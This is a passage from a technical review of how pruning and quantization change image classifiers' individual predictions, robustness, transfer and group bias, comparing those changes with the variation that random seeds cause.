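where $p_c$ and $p'_c$ are the probabilities they give to class $c$, and $\gamma$ and $\gamma'$ are their margins. If both margins are at least 0.5, the probabilities must differ by more than 0.5 in total before the predictions can.

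A changed prediction affects accuracy only if the old or the new class is the labelled one, and it can do so in either direction. Suppose that compression changes 5% of a network's predictions on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, as follows:

| Dense network | Compressed network | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 37,100 |
| Right | Wrong | 900 |
| Wrong | Right | 900 |
| Wrong | Wrong, with a different class | 700 |
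| Wrong | Wrong, with the same class | 10,400 |

Both networks get 38,000 images right, so both score exactly 76%. If $g$ is the share of images gained, $l$ the share lost and $r$ the share that goes from one wrong class to another, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = g - l, \qquad \text{churn} = g + l + r$$

Churn is the share of images on which the original and compressed networks predict different classes. Accuracy limits churn only loosely. The networks must agree on any image they both classify correctly, so churn can't exceed the sum of their error rates. If both have 76% accuracy, churn can be anywhere from 0 to 48%.

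### Sampling error and seeds

Some of the variation in accuracy and in predictions has nothing to do with compression, and we need to know how much before blaming compression for the rest. One source is the choice of test images. For a network that scores 76.7% on 50,000 images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.767 \times 0.233}{50{,}000}} \approx 0.0019$$

or 0.19 points. A different set of 50,000 similar photographs could easily move the score by 0.3 points.

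Comparing two networks on the same images is more precise, because the images on which they agree cancel out. For $n$ images, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{(g + l - (g-l)^2)/n}$, which is only 0.08 points in the worked example. So a loss of 0.2 points after compression can be real even though it is about the size of the sampling error of either score.

Random seeds are another source of variation. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 50 seeds. Accuracy ranged from 75.25% to 75.69%, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points. All the runs started from the same pretrained network, so training from scratch might produce a wider range. Across 10,000 short runs from scratch on CIFAR-10, accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%.

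Individual predictions vary far more than accuracy does. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several datasets, changing only the random choices. The last two columns of the table split the images by whether the first network of a pair gets them right.

| Dataset and network | Error | Churn | Churn where the first network is right | Churn where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
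| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 6.0% | 5.7% | 2.6% | 53.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 26.7% | 26.8% | 11.4% | 68.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-v2-50 | 24.0% | 15.2% | 5.9% | 44.8% |

Two ImageNet networks with the same design, the same training images and nearly the same accuracy thus disagree on about 7,600 of the 50,000 validation images. As the last two columns show, each network is right on about 2,230 images that the other gets wrong, and both are wrong but choose different classes on some 3,150.

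Very small differences can cause churn. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues fixed the starting weights and image order for a network on CIFAR-10, churn disappeared on CPUs but was still 3.7% on GPUs, because GPU arithmetic isn't exactly repeatable. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), pairs of small ResNets disagreed on 10.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images, although the standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.26 points.

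On the two CIFAR datasets, churn almost equals the error rate. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) reports the same pattern and proves that it follows if the networks' votes are well calibrated. This means, for example, that among images that 70% of the networks classify as cats and 30% as dogs, 70% are cats and 30% are dogs. Two networks disagree on such an image with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. A single network is wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, which is also 0.42. On ImageNet, churn is well below the error rate, so the networks often make the same mistake. Wrong labels may be part of the reason, since all the networks that correctly identify a mislabeled object give the same answer and are counted as wrong.

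### Why so much churn barely moves accuracy

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, explains how predictions can vary so much while accuracy stays nearly constant. Jordan trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points. If mistakes on different images are independent, like tosses of differently weighted coins, the standard deviation should be

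$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)}$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of runs that get image $i$ wrong. This formula gives 0.145 points, almost the measured value. One pair of test images shows the independence directly. Of the 60,000 networks, 36.2% got one image right and 60.7% got the other right. Independence predicts that 21.97% would get both right, and 21.83% did.

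Independent mistakes largely cancel. Suppose that all networks agree on 45,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet images, and that each is independently right half the time on the other 5,000. Two networks will then disagree on about 2,500 images, a churn of 5%. But the difference in how many they get right has a standard deviation of only 50 images, or 0.1 percentage points.

Jordan also estimated how much networks trained with different random seeds vary in true accuracy, meaning accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images. The standard deviation was 0.033 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.034 points for 1,000 ResNet-18s on ImageNet, so the choice of seed hardly affects true accuracy. When Jordan split the CIFAR-10 test images into two halves, the best quarter of networks on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

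High churn with unchanged accuracy is therefore not by itself a sign that compression has damaged a network, because retraining a dense network produces the same combination. Damage should show up as prediction changes that recur across seeds, or as more changes than seeds alone would cause.

### Thirty networks per setting

Hooker and colleagues looked for changes that recur across training runs. They used thirty ResNet-50s for each setting to partly average out differences between seeds, then compared the dense and compressed networks class by class and image by image. Besides pruning, they tested three kinds of quantization without further training: 16-bit floating point (float16), 8-bit weights, and 8-bit integers throughout, calibrated on 100 training images.

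Their class-level test subtracts each network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on one class. Welch's t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages, then compares the thirty dense values with the thirty compressed ones. The class counts as affected if a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance no more than 5% of the time. An affected class has lost either more or less accuracy than the network as a whole.

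A test like this needs many networks, because accuracy on a single class can vary greatly from run to run. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) cites an earlier finding that randomness in hardware and software alone changed accuracy on a class by up to 52.4%.

For each image, Hooker and colleagues compared the most common prediction among the thirty dense networks with the most common prediction among the thirty compressed networks. If the two differ, the image is a Pruning Identified Exemplar, or PIE. The definition doesn't use the image's label, so the dense networks' most common prediction can be wrong. It also doesn't depend on how many predictions change. An image is a PIE if the predictions go from 30–0 for "canoe" to 30–0 for "paddle", but also if they go from 16–14 for "canoe" to 16–14 for "paddle".

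The table gives the ImageNet results. The dense networks averaged 76.68%.

| Compression | Top-1 accuracy | Points lost | Affected classes (of 1,000) | PIEs (of 50,000 images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Float16 | 76.65% | 0.03 | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit whole numbers | 76.46% | 0.22 | 119 | 2,093 |
| 8-bit weights | 76.10% | 0.58 | 144 | 2,193 |
| 30% sparse | 76.46% | 0.22 | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% sparse | 75.87% | 0.81 | 170 | 2,193 |
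| 70% sparse | 75.02% | 1.66 | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% sparse | 72.60% | 4.08 | 637 | 5,136 |

At 90% sparsity, more than half of the classes are affected and a tenth of the images are PIEs. Among the affected classes, the average loss was far larger than the average gain. Hooker and colleagues conclude that pruning preserves the overall score by sacrificing accuracy on a small subset of classes.

### What chance alone would produce

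A thousand tests at the 5% level should flag about 50 classes even if compression changes nothing, and that number would typically vary by about 7 if the tests are independent. The 58 classes flagged for float16 are what chance would produce, and the 68 at 30% sparsity are only slightly more. The other counts are well above chance. If 5% of the unaffected classes are false alarms, about 340 classes are really affected at 70% sparsity, about 620 at 90%, and about 70 and 100 at the two 8-bit settings.

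The PIE counts need a larger correction. Float16 lowers accuracy by 0.03 points, about the difference one would expect from seeds alone between two averages of thirty networks. Yet it yields 2,019 PIEs, more than removing 30% of the weights does. Hooker and colleagues report no comparison between two sets of dense networks, which would have shown how many PIEs arise without compression.

We can estimate that number from the churn between seeds. Suppose that on some images the networks split their votes between two classes, and that the share of votes for one class is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Two single networks will then disagree on a third of these images, while the majority votes of two sets of thirty networks will disagree on about a tenth. A churn of 15.2% therefore requires about 46% of images to be of this kind. The majorities would disagree on a tenth of those,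 which is 4.6% of the validation set, or about 2,300 PIEs. Lopsided votes are probably more common than close ones, which would lower the estimate somewhat. The same calculation for CIFAR-10 gives about 170 PIEs among 10,000 images, and Hooker and colleagues found between 114 and 144 at sparsities up to 70%.

About 2,000 of the ImageNet PIEs in every row probably come from differences in random seeds. Rane found that converting one ResNet-50 to 16-bit numbers changed only 10 of 7,854 predictions, so float16 copies of the thirty dense networks could hardly have produced 2,019 PIEs. Hooker and colleagues write that they trained a separate population of networks for each compression method, so their float16 row most likely compares two sets of seeds.

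With float16 as the baseline, there are about 1,050 extra PIEs at 70% sparsity, about 3,100 at 90%, and few or none at 50% sparsity or at 8 bits. The excess at 70% and 90% is too large for differences between seeds to explain, but it isn't large compared with the drop in top-1 accuracy. That drop was 1.66 points at 70% sparsity, or 830 fewer correct answers, and 4.08 points at 90%, or 2,040 fewer. There are only 1.3 to 1.5 times as many extra PIEs as lost correct answers.

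Hooker and colleagues also show that PIEs are hard for dense networks. A dense network classifies 39.81% of the PIEs at 90% sparsity correctly, compared with 81.20% of the other images. Some of this gap follows from the definition of a PIE, because when thirty networks are evenly split between two classes, their average accuracy on that image can't be much above 50%, whatever its label. Dense accuracy is only 26% on the PIEs found at 30% sparsity. If the PIEs at 90% include about as many of these closely split images, the dense networks must get roughly 47% of the additional ones right. Heavy pruning thus seems to affect images that dense networks classify better than the closely split ones, though still worse than average.

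The CelebA results are harder to use. Hooker and colleagues classify 16.17% of the test images as PIEs at 90% sparsity, with 50.41% accuracy on them and 94.10% on the rest. Those figures imply an overall accuracy of 87%, but the reported overall accuracy is also 94.10%, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong.

### How much an affected class loses

A class can count as affected without losing much accuracy. Each class has only 50 validation images, and two dense networks typically disagree on four or five of them, with one right and the other wrong. If mistakes are independent, the accuracy of a typical class varies by about 3 points between seeds, and an average over thirty networks varies by about 0.55. The test can detect a difference of about 1.5 points between two such averages, which is less than the 2 points that a single image contributes. "637 affected classes" therefore means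 that small shifts are very common at 90% sparsity, not that the network has forgotten 637 classes.

We also wouldn't expect a less accurate network to lose the same number of points in every class. A class whose images nearly all have large margins would lose little. Hooker and colleagues' null hypothesis is that every class keeps the same fraction of its accuracy. At 90% sparsity, a class with 96% accuracy would then lose 5.1 points and one with 40% would lose 2.1. But their test compares differences in points, so it could flag the less accurate class even though its loss is exactly proportional.

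A better control would be a dense network of the same accuracy, such as one with narrower layers or a shorter training run. If switching to that network affected as many classes as pruning does, the uneven losses would be a feature of less accurate networks in general. Hooker and colleagues don't include such a network, but their quantized networks provide a partial comparison.

They conclude that quantization damages classes less unevenly than pruning, because 8-bit integer quantization affects 119 classes and pruning to 90% sparsity affects 637. But those two settings differ greatly in accuracy. At the same accuracy of 76.46%, the quantized networks have 119 affected classes and the 30% sparse ones have 68. The other quantized setting, which loses 0.58 points, also has about as many affected classes as the pruned networks would suggest. The number of affected classes seems to depend mainly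 on how much accuracy was lost, whichever method was used.

If so, better training should reduce the uneven damage along with the average loss. Kuznedelev and colleagues' 90% sparse ResNet-50, which was trained for longer, lost only 0.29 points and might have far fewer than 637 affected classes. On CIFAR-10, Hooker and colleagues' 90% sparse networks lost 0.39 points, and only two of the ten classes were affected. Chance would produce two or more affected classes about one time in twelve.

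### Wrong labels and images with several right answers

Hooker and colleagues asked 85 volunteers to describe 1,230 ImageNet images, about half of them PIEs, without saying which were which.

| Description | PIEs | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong or inadequate | 20.05% | 8.90% |
| Several objects | 59.15% | 39.53% |
| Requires a fine distinction between similar classes | 43.55% | 8.90% |
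| Abstract depiction, such as a painting or cartoon | 5.76% | 3.43% |
| Corrupted, for example blurred, or black and white | 13.72% | 14.37% |

Pruning-identified exemplars (PIEs), the images that pruned and dense networks tend to label differently, differ most from other images in how often they require fine distinctions, such as telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab. Corrupted images were no more common among PIEs than among other images, but pruned networks lost more accuracy than dense ones when Hooker and colleagues added noise or blur to the photographs.

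On many of these images, a changed prediction does little harm. If a photograph shows a canoe and a paddle, both answers are reasonable, but only one counts as correct in ImageNet. A network that switches between them gains or loses a correct answer, depending on which one is the label. If the label is wrong, a better prediction can lower top-1 accuracy.

Audits confirm that such images are common, though their estimates differ because they count different things. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) compares several audits, including one that used software to find suspicious labels and five online workers to check them. That audit estimated that about 20% of the validation labels are wrong. In another audit, raters accepted none of the proposed classes for 6% of the images, according to *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026). The volunteers' answers, weighted by how common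 PIEs are, imply that 9 to 10% of the labels are wrong or inadequate.

These errors are concentrated among the images that classifiers get wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* examines ImageNet-Hard, a test set of images that are difficult for classifiers, about half of which come from ImageNet. Among the images that could be matched to the earlier audit, the raters had accepted none of the proposed classes for 39%, compared with 6% in the validation set as a whole. Selecting images that networks get wrong therefore also selects bad labels, and selecting images on which networks disagree probably does too.

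The study compares PIEs with all other images, so it can't separate the effects of pruning from traits common to any image on which models disagree. At every level of compression, about 2,000 PIEs seem to come from differences between seeds, so many of the ambiguous images would probably turn up without pruning. It would be useful to know whether images on which only the seeds disagree look the same to volunteers as PIEs do.

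Better labels could help separate harmless changes from real mistakes. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes new annotations for the validation set that mark the objects in each image and allow several labels. Counting any valid label as correct makes the test more lenient, so the scores aren't comparable with ordinary top-1 accuracy. To restore a strict test, the project also scores networks on crops that each contain a single annotated object. Comparing dense and 90% sparse networks again on these crops would show how much of the loss remains when only one answer is right.

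### Comparing a network with its own compressed version

The networks of Hooker and colleagues differed in both seed and compression. Comparing each compressed network with the dense network it came from removes the effect of the seed. In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) did this for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. They trained the dense network, removed its smallest weights in several rounds, and retrained it fully after each round. They then compared the pruned networks' predictions with the dense network's on test images with varying amounts of random noise.

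The pruned networks agreed with their parent clearly more often than a separately trained dense network did. Agreement fell as sparsity increased. So at moderate sparsity, pruning a network changes its predictions less than retraining it from a new seed does.

The pruned networks also relied on much the same parts of each image as their parent. For 2,000 test images, Liebenwein and colleagues blanked out the least informative pixels one after another until only a tenth remained. Pixels that were enough for the parent to predict confidently were also enough for its pruned versions, but not for the separately trained network. This similarity disappeared at 98% sparsity, where the pruned network had also lost accuracy.

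Rane's study does the same for quantization. It converts trained networks with four widely used software packages and compares every prediction with the original's. The test images are 7,854 validation photographs from twenty ImageNet classes. All 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit precision, including conversions of a language model, reproduced every prediction. The differences in the table therefore come from 8-bit rounding. The last column compares two 8-bit versions of the same network, calibrated on different sets of 256 images.

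| Network | Software | Change in accuracy, in points | Predictions changed | Disagreement between two calibrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ONNX Runtime | −0.15 | 4.07% | 3.44% |
| | LiteRT | −0.42 | 2.42% | 1.60% |
| | ExecuTorch | −0.48 | 2.48% | 1.73% |
| | TensorRT | −1.86 | 8.11% | 6.57% |
| DeiT-T | LiteRT | −0.06 | 3.65% | 4.16% |
| | ONNX Runtime | −0.80 | 9.73% | 11.18% |
| MobileNetV3 | ExecuTorch | −2.57 | 10.19% | 9.33% |
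| EfficientNet-B0 | ExecuTorch | −9.33 | 16.97% | 12.55% |

The first row is a real case of the cancellation in the worked example. ONNX Runtime changed about 320 of ResNet-50's predictions. It corrected 102 mistakes and introduced 114, and the remaining hundred or so went from one wrong class to another. Accuracy is also a poor guide to which conversion changes the fewest predictions. LiteRT changed far fewer than ONNX Runtime but appears to have lost more accuracy, although the difference is within the margin of error.

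A churn of 4% is about a quarter of the 15.2% that Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured between seeds. The comparison is rough, because Rane used only twenty classes and expects higher rates on all thousand. Part of the change depends on the calibration images. Two 8-bit versions of the same network disagree with each other about as often as either disagrees with the original, so many of the changed predictions aren't determined just by storing the weights in 8 bits.

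Compressed language models show similar results. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reports that quantized models often give many answers that differ from the original model's, while their accuracy stays within 1% of the original. *As easy as PIE* (2025) applies the PIE definition to pruned language models and finds that PIEs are concentrated among the most influential examples but spread more widely as pruning increases.

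Where 8-bit rounding preserves accuracy, it mostly changes predictions that were already close. In DeiT-T, 84% of the predictions that LiteRT changed were for the 10% of images with the smallest margins. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026) found the same pattern in a small network on CIFAR-10. When rounding sharply lowers accuracy, as it did in MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet-B0, confident predictions change too.

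Engineers can check a conversion by testing it on images with small margins. Rane searched a separate pool of 2,000 training images for the 200 on which the original network had the smallest margins. LiteRT changed 51 of ResNet-50's predictions on these images and 10 on 200 random images. Across all the image classifiers, each of the 40 conversions that changed 0.5% or more of the test predictions also changed at least one prediction on the small-margin images, while the 27 exact conversions changed none.

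## Rare images, corrupted images and new tasks as tests of compressed classifiers

An ordinary test set contains few unusual images, so a compressed network could fail on most of them with little effect on its top-1 accuracy. Pruned networks generally lose about as much accuracy on new photographs as on the ImageNet validation set, and they usually adapt well to new tasks. But heavy pruning can make a network much more sensitive to noise, and extreme pruning can strengthen its biases even when its overall accuracy stays about the same.

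### Memorizing rare examples

Neural networks usually fit nearly all their training images, even mislabelled ones. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested an explanation of why this helps. Many classes include rare kinds of image that may appear only once in the training set, such as a bobsled photographed from an odd angle. A network will probably classify a similar test image correctly only if it has memorized that one example. Training can't distinguish a rare kind of image from a mislabelled one by a single example, so a network that does well on rare images also memorizes useless labels.

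They define the memorization of training image $i$, with pixels $x_i$ and label $y_i$, as

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \mid i \text{ in the training set}] - \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \mid i \text{ left out}]$$

where $h$ is a trained network. If networks that trained on an image get it right 95% of the time and other networks get it right 20% of the time, its memorization is 0.75.

Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 ResNet-50s, each on a random 70% of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, because leaving out each image in turn would take far too many training runs. About 1,400 networks therefore trained on any given image, and about 600 did not. The same runs also show how much each training image affects accuracy on each test image.

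About 32% of the training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for the same number of random images. Feldman and Zhang also found 1,641 pairs in which a memorized training image raised accuracy on one test image by at least 15 points. These pairs involved 1,462 test images, or 2.92% of the test set, and 1,298 of those images appeared in only one pair. The pairs with the largest effects were mostly near-duplicates, but most pairs overall showed similar objects in unrelated photographs.

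On CIFAR-100, removing the training images in such pairs lowered accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of this loss came from the 888 test images in the pairs, where accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%.

Feldman and Zhang expect compression to limit memorization and so harm under-represented groups most, but they didn't test any compressed networks. Experiments by Peste and colleagues fit this prediction, since their networks memorized wrong labels in the dense phases of training and often lost them in the sparse phases.

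Such a loss would be easy to miss. If accuracy on the 1,462 ImageNet images fell by 27 points, as it did on the corresponding CIFAR-100 images, overall top-1 accuracy would fall by only 0.8 points. That is more than the 0.29 points that Kuznedelev and colleagues lost at 90% sparsity after long training, so their network probably kept most of the benefit of memorization, unless it gained accuracy on other images. Feldman and Zhang published their estimates, so one could test the prediction by comparing dense and pruned networks on these images.

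### Noise, blur and other corruptions

Hooker and colleagues tested their pruned ResNet-50s on ImageNet-C, which adds artificial noise, blur, fog and other corruptions to the validation images. The networks had trained only on uncorrupted photographs. The table shows top-1 accuracy for seven of the twelve corruptions they report.

| Images | Dense | 70% sparse | 90% sparse | Points lost at 90% | Relative loss at 90% |
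|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 76.68% | 75.02% | 72.60% | 4.08 | 5.3% |
| Brightness | 69.49% | 67.50% | 64.12% | 5.37 | 7.7% |
| Elastic distortion | 57.09% | 55.09% | 52.81% | 4.28 | 7.5% |
| Contrast | 42.30% | 41.34% | 38.04% | 4.26 | 10.1% |
| Zoom blur | 37.16% | 34.60% | 31.78% | 5.38 | 14.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 45.43% | 42.01% | 32.88% | 12.55 | 27.6% |
| Shot noise | 43.82% | 39.88% | 30.80% | 13.02 | 29.7% |
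| Impulse noise | 42.23% | 37.91% | 25.29% | 16.94 | 40.1% |

(The paper's text names shot noise as the worst case, but its table shows that the 40% loss belongs to impulse noise.)

Hooker and colleagues emphasize the relative loss, which looks large wherever the dense network already does badly. Pruning lowers accuracy by 5.4 points under both brightness changes and zoom blur, but this is 8% of the dense network's accuracy for brightness and 14% for zoom blur. Across the nine corruptions other than noise, the loss is between 4.0 and 6.0 points, not much more than on uncorrupted images.

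Pruning lowers accuracy on noisy images by three to four times as many points as on uncorrupted images, and the ratio grows as pruning gets heavier. Under impulse noise, the loss is 2.6 times the loss on uncorrupted images at 70% sparsity and 4.2 times at 90%. For brightness, the ratio rises only from 1.2 to 1.3.

The cause may be that sparse filters average out less noise. Each filter in ResNet-50's first layer combines 147 pixel values, and averaging that many would reduce independent noise about twelvefold. If pruning left only 15 of those weights, the reduction would be about fourfold. This guess would be easy to test by leaving the first layer dense, as Gale and colleagues did.

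### Photographs chosen because networks fail on them

Hooker and colleagues also report that pruning to 90% sparsity cuts accuracy on ImageNet-A by 60%, from 0.89% (about 67 of its 7,500 images) to 0.36% (about 27). Even the dense networks score this low because Dan Hendrycks and co-workers selected unaltered photographs that ResNet-50s had misclassified.

The drop of about half a point is too large to be sampling error, but a relative loss is a poor measure when the starting accuracy is almost zero. At 30% sparsity, for example, a relative loss of 14% amounts to about ten photographs. Top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the label is among the five highest-scoring classes, is somewhat more informative. It fell from 7.56% to 4.47%, a relative loss of 41%. The pruned networks seem to do worse on these photographs, but the test doesn't show whether a dense network with 72.6%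 accuracy on ordinary images would do better.

### Pruned networks that are more robust

Whether pruning makes a network more sensitive to corrupted images depends on the method. Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) compared six compression methods in *A Winning Hand*, using CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images. Gradual magnitude pruning and one-shot pruning followed by fine-tuning made networks less robust, especially at high sparsity, but several methods related to lottery tickets made them more robust than dense networks.

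Two of these methods, learning-rate rewinding and Frankle and colleagues' weight rewinding, prune in rounds. Learning-rate rewinding keeps the trained weights and resets only the learning rate. A third method, edgepopup, leaves the weights at their random starting values and searches for a subset of them that classifies well.

The table gives results for ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity. AugMix is a form of data augmentation, the practice of altering training images to make them more varied. It blends each image with several altered copies of itself, but doesn't use the kinds of corruption in the test.

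| Network | Clean images | Corrupted images | Clean, with AugMix | Corrupted, with AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 95.1% | 73.7% | 95.5% | 89.2% |
| Weight rewinding | 95.2% | 74.3% | 95.7% | 89.7% |
| Learning-rate rewinding | 95.6% | 76.1% | 96.3% | 89.8% |
| Edgepopup, one threshold for all layers | 94.1% | 76.0% | 94.4% | 87.9% |

The rewinding methods had far more training. With $n$ rounds of pruning, an ordinary run of $T$ epochs and a return to epoch $r$ each time, they take

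$$(n+1)T - nr$$

epochs. For ten rounds, with $T = 160$ and $r = 12$, that is 1,640 epochs, about ten times as many as the dense network had.

Diffenderfer and colleagues changed fine-tuning into learning-rate rewinding one step at a time, at 95% sparsity, to find out which part of the procedure matters. With longer fine-tuning after a single round of pruning, accuracy on corrupted images was 70.9%. Resetting the learning rate raised it to 72.6%, and dividing the pruning into four or more rounds raised it to at least 75%. But each extra round also adds nearly a full training run, so the experiment can't separate the effect of repeated pruning from that of longer training. A dense network with the same number of restarts would be a better control. The edgepopup result is harder to attribute to longer training, because the weights in that network are never trained.

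These results don't contradict those of Hooker and colleagues, who used gradual pruning, one of the methods that also reduced robustness on CIFAR-10-C. The size of the network relative to the task may matter too. Diffenderfer and colleagues note that Liebenwein and colleagues found that a lottery-ticket method reduced robustness more in smaller networks. ImageNet is a much harder task than CIFAR-10, and Diffenderfer and colleagues didn't test whether their results hold on ImageNet-C.

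Augmentation affects robustness much more than pruning does. AugMix raised the dense network's accuracy on corrupted images by 15.5 points, while pruning with learning-rate rewinding raised it by 2.4 points without AugMix and by 0.6 with it. Training on images with Gaussian noise raised the dense network's accuracy under such noise from 46.5% to 91.3%, but lowered its accuracy on foggy images from 88.2% to 81.9%. Training on noisy images might therefore considerably reduce the noise sensitivity that Hooker and colleagues found. It might not eliminate it, since Liebenwein and colleagues found that pruned networks could remain more brittle than dense ones even when both were trained with augmentation.

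### New photographs and new tasks

A milder test uses new photographs of the same classes. *How Well Do Sparse ImageNet Models Transfer?* (Iofinova, Peste and colleagues, 2022) tested pruned ResNet-50s on ImageNetV2, a set of images gathered to resemble the original validation set. At 95% sparsity, a network pruned with AC/DC lost 3.7 points of accuracy on the original images and 3.4 on the new ones. At 90%, a gradually pruned network lost 2.1 and 1.9 points. The losses on the new photographs should have been larger if pruned networks had a general weakness that didn't show up on the original validation set.

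The 95% sparse AC/DC network lost 2.7 points instead of 3.7 on the original images when scored against labels that human annotators had reassessed. Wrong or overly narrow labels may account for some of the difference, although the reassessed labels also make the test easier for every network.

Transfer learning is a harder test, because the network has to classify objects it wasn't trained to distinguish. Iofinova and colleagues adapted the pruned networks to twelve other datasets in two ways. In the first, they kept all the ImageNet layers fixed and trained only a new final layer on top of them. In the second, they trained all the remaining weights and left the pruned ones at zero. The table gives accuracy for six of the datasets, using the most accurate of several pruning methods in each case.

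| Dataset | Dense, final layer only | 90% sparse, final layer only | Dense, all weights | 90% sparse, remaining weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft models | 49.2% | 56.6% | 83.6% | 84.9% |
| Car models | 53.4% | 60.5% | 90.3% | 90.0% |
| Flowers | 91.6% | 93.0% | 95.0% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.6% | 74.3% | 85.6% | 84.4% |
| Pets | 92.6% | 92.0% | 93.4% | 92.7% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 60.1% | 59.8% | 64.8% | 63.0% |

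Across all twelve datasets, the sparse networks average 1.4 points higher than the dense ones when only the final layer is trained, mostly because of the aircraft and car datasets. They average about 0.3 points lower when all the remaining weights are trained. These averages favor the sparse networks, because they use the best method for each dataset, chosen after seeing its accuracy, while there is only one kind of dense network. Even so, there is no sign that the removed weights held information that new tasks generally need.

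The pruning method matters more than these averages show. At 80% sparsity, the network pruned with WoodFisher scored 76.7% on ImageNet and the one pruned with AC/DC scored 76.2%, compared with 76.8% for the dense network. But when only a new final layer was trained to classify aircraft, the WoodFisher network reached about 40% and the AC/DC network about 55%. Networks with nearly equal ImageNet accuracy can evidently contain features that differ greatly in how useful they are for other tasks.

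When all the remaining weights were trained, the ranking reversed, and WoodFisher and gradual pruning did best. Iofinova and colleagues suggest that AC/DC did worse here because it removes every weight from more channels, leaving fewer features to adjust. Networks with 98% of their weights removed tended to transfer less well in both settings.

### Accuracy and bias across groups of people

Some groups of people are rare in many photographic datasets, so if the memorization argument is right, pruning should harm them most. Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, found this pattern in a ResNet-18 that classified faces by ethnicity. In their dataset, UTKFace, 42% of the faces are labeled "White" and 7% are labeled "Others". As they removed more weights, accuracy on the largest group held steady or rose, while accuracy on the smallest fell sharply.

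They explain this with an upper limit on the rise in the loss for group $a$:

$$R(a) \le \lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_a\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + \text{higher-order terms}$$

Here $\delta$ is the change in the weights, $g_a$ is the gradient of the group's loss, and $\lambda_a$ is the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian. At a minimum of the total loss, the gradients of the groups cancel out, but each one can still be large. With two groups that make up shares $p_a$ and $p_b$ of the data,

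$$p_a g_a + p_b g_b = 0$$

so if the shares are 90% and 10%, the smaller group's gradient is nine times as large. Its loss can therefore rise much faster when pruning moves the weights. The eigenvalue tends to be larger for groups whose images lie close to the boundary between classes.

This makes the result plausible but doesn't prove the cause. An upper limit is only the most the loss could rise, and an expansion around the trained weights is least reliable for changes as large as those made by heavy pruning.

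Another, simpler explanation is that the ethnic groups were also the classes the network had to predict, so a less certain network that defaulted to the most common class would gain accuracy on the largest group. When Tran and colleagues instead compared age groups in a small network that predicted ethnicity, the gap between the most and least accurately classified groups shrank with pruning, from 17.9 points at 30% sparsity to 13.4 at 90%. Retraining the 90% sparse network to equalize the groups' losses reduced the gap to 5.0 points, but overall accuracy fell from 55.9% to 47.2%.

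Dense networks also do worse on some groups than others, so a gap after pruning isn't necessarily a result of pruning. *Balancing Act* (2023) therefore measures how much each group's accuracy changes from the dense network to the sparse one. *Prune Responsibly* (2020) accounts for a class's accuracy before pruning when modelling its accuracy afterwards. Reviewing earlier work in *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks*, Pham, Ren and colleagues (2025) note that pruning can widen differences between classes but that a small amount may reduce them.

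Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, looked for such changes in ResNet-18s that predicted 40 attributes of the faces in CelebA. They measured bias amplification, or how much a network exaggerates the link between an attribute and a group. If women are 60% of the people with an attribute but 65% of those the network predicts to have it, the amplification is 0.05. The dense networks had an amplification of 0.047 for wavy hair and sex.

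Iofinova and colleagues found no significant rise in any of their measures of bias at 90 to 95% sparsity. Between 95% and 99.5%, bias amplification increased for some attributes, even though average accuracy at 98% and 99% sparsity was 91.5%, higher than the dense networks' 90.4%. The sparser networks made less certain predictions, and their predictions for different attributes were more strongly correlated. The researchers link both changes to the increase in bias.

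Hooker and colleagues found a loss of accuracy on CelebA at a sparsity of only 90%. Iofinova and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results to their longer training and to pruning with one threshold for the whole network instead of pruning each layer equally. Predicting many attributes at once reduced bias. For "oval face", bias amplification with respect to sex was 0.04 in dense networks that predicted all 40 attributes and 0.15 in those that predicted only that one.

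### Separating compression from lower accuracy

A loss is specific to compression if a dense network of the same overall accuracy would not have it. The increase in bias on CelebA meets this test fairly well, because the pruned networks were at least as accurate as the dense ones. WoodFisher's poor result on aircraft does too, because it was nine points below that of a dense network with almost the same ImageNet accuracy.

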